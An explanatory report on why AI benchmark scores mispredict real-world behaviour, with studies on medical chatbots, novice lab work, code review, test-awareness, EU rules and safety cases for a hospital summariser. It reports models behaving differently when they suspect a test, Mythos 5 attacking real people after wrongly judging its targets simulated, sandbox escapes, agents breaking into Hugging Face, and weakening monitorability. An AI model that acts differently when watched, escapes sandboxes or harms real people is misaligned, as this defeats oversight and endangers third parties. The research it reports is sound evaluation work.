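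The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly and asked them the same questions. The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition.

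| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, whichever model they had. The control group's odds of success (successes divided by failures) were 1.76 times as high, which means it named a relevant condition in a little under half of its answers.

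The three models' average success rate fell from 95% to about 69% when a participant rather than a doctor described the case, and then to less than 35% when the participant had to write down an answer. The second drop was larger, so a model that always mentioned the right condition would not have solved the problem.

To find out what caused the first loss, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out important information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else. The models made mistakes too. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Thirty conversations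 are enough to show that these problems happen, but too few to show how often.

The second loss seems to come from people not knowing which suggestion to believe. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

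The models also did much worse at choosing the right course of action, which matters most to someone with a bad headache. Even with the full scenario, they chose correctly only 56.3% of the time. Participants using them were right in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. A company that advertised only the 95% figure would be leaving out both results.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests could have predicted this. They picked 236 exam questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a popular medical benchmark, and found that the models' accuracy on these questions was largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

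The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people. They also varied too little, choosing the right course of action either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Their results predicted real people's choices of action only weakly, and didn't predict which conditions real people would name. A hospital that tested its chatbot on simulated patients to save money could therefore badly misjudge how well it would work with real ones.

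The trial also differed from real use. The participants weren't ill but were acting from a written description, and a person in pain might try harder or panic. The scenarios covered common conditions, and results could differ for rare ones. The three models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people would get better results with them. A model that asks good follow-up questions, as a doctor does, might reduce the first loss. To reduce the second, it would probably have to offer fewer suggestions and explain them better.

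Medical training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and did worse than the AI alone. In another study, doctors who used a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors who didn't, and the model alone did better. This matters for the hospital's record summariser, whose main safeguard is the doctor who reads its output.

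### Novices in a biology laboratory

By mid-2025, models could beat expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about twice the experts' average. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models of that generation would help beginners do hands-on laboratory work of this kind.

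The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They chose these models for their scores on biology benchmarks and used them without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), so these filters can't explain the results.

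The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether they finished all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus).

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
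| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

The first row shows no benefit, but it depends on only nine people. Even if ten people with models and five without had finished, the difference would not have passed the usual statistical test, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. The difference in growing cells was statistically significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but not across all participants. When the researchers divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also combined the results of all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical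 task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is the most likely explanation, and a very large one is unlikely.

Part of the reason was bad advice. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but to help with assembling DNA they had to analyse genetic sequences and recommend specific materials, which they often did incorrectly. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones.

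Lack of manual skill is the other likely reason. The Virology Capabilities Test is answered on a screen, so it can't measure whether someone can keep a cell culture free of contamination. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and move things. This evidence is indirect because the trial did not separate a lack of manual skill from a lack of good advice.

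Beginners gain much more from models when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to several leading models beat novices without them on seven of eight biology benchmarks. They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. This fits the idea that the laboratory itself was a large part of the difficulty, although the two studies also differed in other ways. As in the medical trial, people with models often did worse than the models alone.

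Models have improved since the laboratory trial. GPT-5.5 did better than o3 on the virology test, and Anthropic has reported results for the still newer Claude Mythos 5.2 from an exercise in which teams wrote reports on biological scenarios. According to Anthropic's figures, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that reproducing the reports written with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for reports written with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The virology and report-writing results suggest that models now save more time on planning, but they don't show how many of Hong and colleagues' beginners would finish the laboratory work with a 2026 model. A repeat of the trial could well give a different result.

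### Code that passes its tests

Software seems to be an easier case, because a program can check another program. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model changes the project's code, and the benchmark runs tests to check whether the change fixes the problem. In a real project, however, a maintainer (a person responsible for the code) decides whether to accept the change.

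Researchers asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 changes written by AI as they would review any other contribution. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. The changes came from five models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the oldest, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were the newest. All but 31 of the changes had passed the automated tests.

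Reviewers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so the researchers also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so the researchers divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would therefore score 50%.

Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Models scored 24 percentage points lower on average when maintainers judged their changes than when the automated grader did. Without the correction, the gap was 35 points, so the reviewers' strictness or inconsistency accounted for about a third of it.

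Some of the rejected changes had serious faults that the tests missed. They didn't fix the problem, or they broke something else in the project. Others worked, but their code was long-winded or didn't follow the project's conventions. A test that only runs the program can't detect this, but maintainers care about it because they will have to read and modify the code for years.

Such tests can also miss improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which made more of the changes acceptable to maintainers but could not affect the automated score. The grader was also occasionally too strict. Maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and on one of these they would have accepted a change.

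The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can fix long-winded code after the maintainer comments on it. The researchers therefore don't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and they think better prompts could remove many of the faults. The comparison was lenient in other ways, since the maintainers did not require new tests, as they normally would.

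All five models are more than a year old, and the study gives little indication of how newer ones would do. It also leaves unclear whether the gap between automated scores and maintainers' acceptance rates is growing, shrinking or staying the same. The automated scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the acceptance rates, but when the researchers included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1.

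### Models that did better in use than in the test

In all three studies so far, the test gave too favourable a picture. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), both at OpenAI, found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied whether AI agents heed warnings and restrictions that they come across during a long task, by comparing six models' results on a safety test with the same models' behaviour in comparable situations in real use.

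All six models had higher success rates in real use than in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a news report on the research. The real situations came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The test therefore made the models look considerably more reckless than they were.

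This is probably because the models recognised the test but misidentified its purpose. Their written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they took it to be about resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads). A model that expects hidden instructions may mistake a genuine warning for one and ignore it.

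These figures alone could be misleading, since a model might guess the test's purpose wrongly in the cases that are hardest anyway. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also ran an experiment that varied what the model was told. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose lowered the rate. The model's assumption about the test's purpose therefore affected its behaviour.

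The test cases only roughly matched real ones, so some of the gap may reflect easier situations in real use. Six models from one company are also a small sample. As OpenAI points out in *How we measure alignment*, its overview of such methods, the test could still help a developer choose between two models. It gave the wrong success rate for both, but models that scored better on it tended to do better in real use.

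### When a model suspects a test

Models can recognise a test from details such as artificial data, a tool that gives inconsistent replies, or an obstacle that looks planted. They have become better at this as their capabilities have improved. Researchers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this method may become less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

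A clean test result can be much less informative if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 tests, but in 960 of them it considers that it may be in a test. If suspicion changes its behaviour, only the other 40 tests show how it acts when it suspects nothing. By the rule of three, 40 clean tests put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 7.5%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000. Even the 7.5% figure assumes that the model had no unstated suspicions in those 40 tests. If suspicion doesn't change its behaviour, all 1,000 tests count. The developer therefore needs to know how much suspicion changes the model's behaviour, and in which direction.

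Safety reports often don't show how a model's awareness of being tested affects its results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post by cheema on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge model then scored how far the model's awareness of being tested had shaped its choices. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the judge linked that awareness to a specific choice or action, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or nothing in the report about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down.

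Developers could try to make tests so realistic that models don't recognise them. OpenAI already builds some from real conversations, but it warns that models can recognise these too. When an agent takes an action that wasn't in the original conversation, another model has to invent the result, and an inconsistency may reveal that the situation isn't real. Newer models may also recognise tests that earlier ones didn't.

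Models also make the opposite mistake. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, through software they depended on (a supply-chain attack). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, but the problem was most marked in Mythos 5.

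A harmful action in a test is a reason to investigate, even if the model wrote that it was only a test. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing such an action because the model thought nobody could get hurt, since a model that wrongly takes real people for simulated ones may do the same thing in real use. But the share of tests in which a model misbehaves can be well above the share of real tasks in which it does, as results from OpenAI's six models show.

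## What evidence do safety decisions use besides a score?

The hospital's managers have to decide about the summariser even though no test predicts exactly how it will behave on the ward. Laws and official guidance describe what kinds of evidence to collect, but mostly leave the people involved to decide what result is good enough.

### What the EU requires

Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. In the instructions for use, the provider must state the system's level of accuracy and how it was measured. The article doesn't set a minimum level or prescribe a particular measure. A company selling the summariser might declare the share of sentences that doctors found correct, or might try to declare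 a ROUGE score, and the hospital would have to judge whether that score was a meaningful measure of accuracy.

The rest of the article covers requirements that a score on a fixed test does not measure. The system must cope with faults in its surroundings, including those caused by its interaction with people, and resist attacks such as tampering with its training data. If it keeps learning in use, the provider must guard against feedback loops. For example, doctors might paste the summariser's text into their own notes, and the model might later train on those notes. A wrong "moderate" in one summary could then make the same error more likely in later ones.

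These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Whether the summariser is high-risk probably depends on whether it counts as a medical device.

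Article 55 of the Act sets different rules for companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and reduce any large-scale risks. They can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its safety and security chapter asks them to combine model evaluations with risk modelling and monitoring after release, and to judge the result against criteria they set beforehand. These evaluations can include benchmarks and methods such as red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55.

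### Guidance on running tests, and what tests predict

In the United States, NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests in January 2026. Its voluntary practices cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. NIST acknowledged that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge, and asked readers when such tests are more or less useful than other methods. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presented its researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents, a quality that accuracy alone doesn't capture.

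A second NIST draft, from August 2026, helps organisations build their own assessments instead of relying on generic tests. According to ANSI (2026), the American standards body, an organisation decides which concepts it wants to measure, then puts the system through "events" that produce data on them. A hospital's events might include summarising a twenty-year file and summarising a file in which two notes disagree.

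NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, has a narrower scope. It excludes red-teaming, tests of agents and the interpretation of results, so a hospital that followed it could run a benchmark properly and still not know what to conclude from the results.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by over 100 experts, concludes that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, a problem it calls the "evaluation gap". In one study it cites, researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In another study, which covered more than 300,000 real interactions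 in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

The first study is better evidence of a gap between scores and behaviour, because it found different behaviour in models with similar scores. The second shows that high-scoring models fail, but models with lower scores might have failed more often. Some pre-release tests predict misbehaviour quite well. OpenAI's simulations based on real conversations usually came within a factor of two to five of the true rate, but they are a different kind of test from a benchmark with an answer key.

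### The evidence behind one release

When developers release a major model, they publish a system card describing how they tested it and what risks they found. In November 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations and Claude Fable 5.2, which has stricter safeguards, for everyone else. The table sorts some of the evidence about this model by the claim it supports. The details come from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) and from the parts of the system card that thezvi quotes.

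| Kind of evidence | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of published software flaws | Found 89.6% of 1,829 | The model is good at finding flaws |
| Exercise with expert teams | No report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | It helps experts plan, but their plans still have serious weaknesses |
| Behaviour in a weakened sandbox | Used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios | It is less inclined to break out than Mythos 5 was |
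| Outside testing | The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model | The assessment doesn't depend only on Anthropic's tests |
| Safeguards | 55% fewer blocked requests than Fable 5.1 | Users run into fewer blocks |
| Monitoring and transcript reviews | Covered training and internal use | Anthropic can look for problems outside formal tests |

The first row shows accuracy as recall. The model found about 1,640 of the known flaws, compared with about 1,490 for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. The figure doesn't count false reports of flaws, and a model might remember some published flaws from its training data. Mozilla's experience is better evidence of practical skill. One of its engineers said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the "vulnerability discovery metrics" of Mythos 5.1 when scanning Firefox. Attackers would value the same skill, so a high score is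 a reason to restrict access as well as a selling point.

The sandbox test measures what the model tends to do. A sandbox is a closed environment meant to isolate a model from other systems, and Anthropic deliberately weakened this one. Most of the roughly 1,800 scenarios could be solved only by escaping, so Mythos 5.2's rate of 3.1% describes behaviour under a strong incentive to escape and isn't a forecast for ordinary work. If every model faced all the scenarios, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points for a rate near 3% and just over 1 point for one near 40%. Mythos 5.2 is therefore not measurably better than Opus 5.5, at 3.3%, but clearly better than Mythos 5, at 39%. Mythos 5.2 also stated more often than other recent Claude models that it might be in a test, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

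The expert exercise relied heavily on opinion, whereas Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial compared people with and without models. In the exercise's scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But the exercise revealed weaknesses that a question set would probably miss. The model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

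The result for safeguards is hard to interpret because a filter can block fewer requests either by raising fewer false alarms or by letting more harmful requests through. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. To check that, testers would have to send requests they know to be harmful and count how many get through.

Anthropic based both of its main conclusions about risk on more than accuracy. It rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, using behavioural tests, internal monitoring, outside testing and research on the model's inner workings. It also judged that the model had not reached Anthropic's second threshold for biological risk, after an assessment that included the expert exercise.

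Thezvi agrees with both conclusions, the first only tentatively, but rejects Anthropic's decision on a third threshold, for models that speed up AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, had recently estimated that AI was making Anthropic's research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. The estimate was for a newer internal model, but thezvi considers that model close enough in ability to the one being assessed that Anthropic could not confidently rule out crossing the threshold. A more precise accuracy score would not settle this dispute, because it is about how to interpret the evidence.

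OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a clearer example of monitoring after release. OpenAI runs monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools for a customer, which takes significant computing power. It also acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol was. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark and 100% on ExploitBench. However, OpenAI planned to give only a group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first. None of the scores on the launch page shows whether those testers would use the abilities responsibly.

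### When a better safeguard doesn't make a safer system

Wu, Zhang and Yu argued in September 2026 that better safeguard scores do not show that a deployed system is safer. In an invented example of how scores and safety can differ, a company's filter catches 90% of harmful requests, and the company suspends a user's account the first time the filter catches one. An attacker has a 10% chance of success, because the first request must get past the filter.

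The company then installs a filter that catches 99% but stops suspending accounts, because too many innocent users had complained. An attacker can now send 100 versions of the same request. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63.

The filter misses a tenth as many requests as before, but a persistent attacker is about six times as likely to succeed, which a test of the filter alone would not show. The old arrangement would also have been weaker against someone who could easily open new accounts.

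A good safeguard can also be missing where it is needed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. After retrospective testing, OpenAI said it believed its production safeguards at the time would have prevented this. Even if that is true, they evidently didn't prevent it in the evaluation. A retrospective test also shows only that safeguards would stop an attack the developer already knows about.

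*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about alignment tests, which typically score a model's outputs for fixed inputs. The hospital would make the equivalent mistake if it tested the model's summaries but never examined what doctors do with them.

### A safety case for the record summariser

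A safety case is one way to combine different kinds of evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of using a system in one specific setting is acceptable. Its author divides an overall claim into smaller claims that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each. A reader can then see which claim has the weakest support.

The hospital's overall claim might be that doctors in the cardiology clinic can use the summariser before appointments if they check each summary, with no more than one uncorrected serious error per 10,000 summaries. The hospital has to choose that limit itself. The table shows the smaller claims and what accuracy, ROUGE-n and perplexity contribute to each.

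| Claim | Main evidence | What the three scores add |
|---|---|---|
| The model can find important facts in a record | Questions about the hospital's own records | Accuracy supports this directly |
| Serious false statements are rare | Doctors compare summaries with the records | None can support it |
| Serious omissions are rare | Doctors list the key facts before reading the summary | None can support it |
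| Doctors correct most serious errors that remain | A trial with planted errors | None can support it |
| The tool works for all patient groups and for long records | Separate results for each | Accuracy gives partial support if reported separately |
| An update has not made the tool worse | The checks above, repeated | A change in ROUGE-n or perplexity is a warning, but a steady score proves little |
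| Staff would notice harm and could stop using the tool | Error reports, regular checks and a way to switch it off | None can support it |

Accuracy supports the first claim well. But a model that answers 99% of questions correctly may still leave the valve out of its summary, so the next two claims need their own evidence. Perplexity has the smallest role, because the hospital can measure it only with access to the model's probabilities.

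The limit of one in 10,000 can now be compared with the evidence. Suppose doctors check 1,000 summaries and find serious errors in ten. In a separate trial, the researchers plant 100 serious errors, and doctors who use the summaries catch 90 of them. The estimated rate of uncorrected errors is

0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001,

or ten per 10,000 summaries, which is ten times the limit. Both figures are uncertain. Allowing about two standard errors on each side, the error rate could be as low as 0.4% and the share that doctors miss as low as 4%. Even if both were that low, there would be 1.6 uncorrected errors per 10,000. The safety case fails, although the model's accuracy on questions about records might be 99%.

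The calculation also shows what would have to improve. If the developer reduced serious errors to two per 1,000 summaries, and links from each sentence to the original note helped doctors catch 95% of them, the estimate would be exactly one uncaught serious error per 10,000 summaries. The hospital would want a lower estimate to allow for uncertainty. It could also exclude the longest records if they caused most of the errors.

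Dividing the problem like this greatly reduces the testing needed. By the rule of three, showing directly that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 summaries without an uncorrected serious error. But this approach assumes that doctors would miss real errors about as often as planted ones. They may miss more, because people probably check more carefully in a trial and because omissions are harder to notice than false statements. If doctors in ordinary use missed 30% of serious errors instead of 10%, the rate would be three times the estimate.

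A safety case can also make a weak argument look respectable. Its author may want to reach a yes and choose assumptions that lead there. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established mechanism for validating, before a release, developers' decisions about how much risk is acceptable. The hospital could at least ask someone who had no part in buying the tool to look for claims that the evidence doesn't support.

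### The case for standard scores

Gathering richer evidence than a score takes far more work. If a doctor needs ten minutes to compare a summary with its record, checking 1,000 summaries takes about 167 hours, and the hospital would have to repeat much of that work after a major update to the model. A program can calculate ROUGE on the same summaries in minutes. A small clinic may therefore have no realistic alternative to published scores.

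Standard scores are also easier to compare. If five suppliers report results on the same benchmark with the same settings, a buyer can at least rule out the worst. Five safety cases would probably make different assumptions about how doctors work and what level of risk is acceptable. Red-teaming results are also hard to compare because, as Bengio and colleagues report, they can depend on the team's members and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. Some researchers doubt that red-teaming results are reproducible at all. A team that finds no problems also hasn't shown that the risk is low.

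A threshold that a developer fixes in advance is harder to argue away than an expert's overall impression. Thezvi thinks Anthropic mostly makes good decisions about whether a slightly better model has crossed a threshold, but he calls those decisions "a function of vibes". He wants Anthropic to specify what higher number would have triggered the biological threshold. The UK's AI Security Institute is looking for measures of how well safeguards work, and for thresholds on those measures that suit a given level of risk, to make decisions about releasing a model more transparent.

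Scores also depend on judgement, but the judgement comes earlier and is easier to overlook. Someone has to choose the questions, write the answer key and set the threshold. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored below the threshold when refusals counted as wrong and above it when they counted as right. Still, writing down a rule before seeing the results limits how far people can adjust it to get the answer they want. The hospital can set such a rule for its richer evidence by deciding, before its doctors check any summaries, how many serious errors would make it reject the tool.
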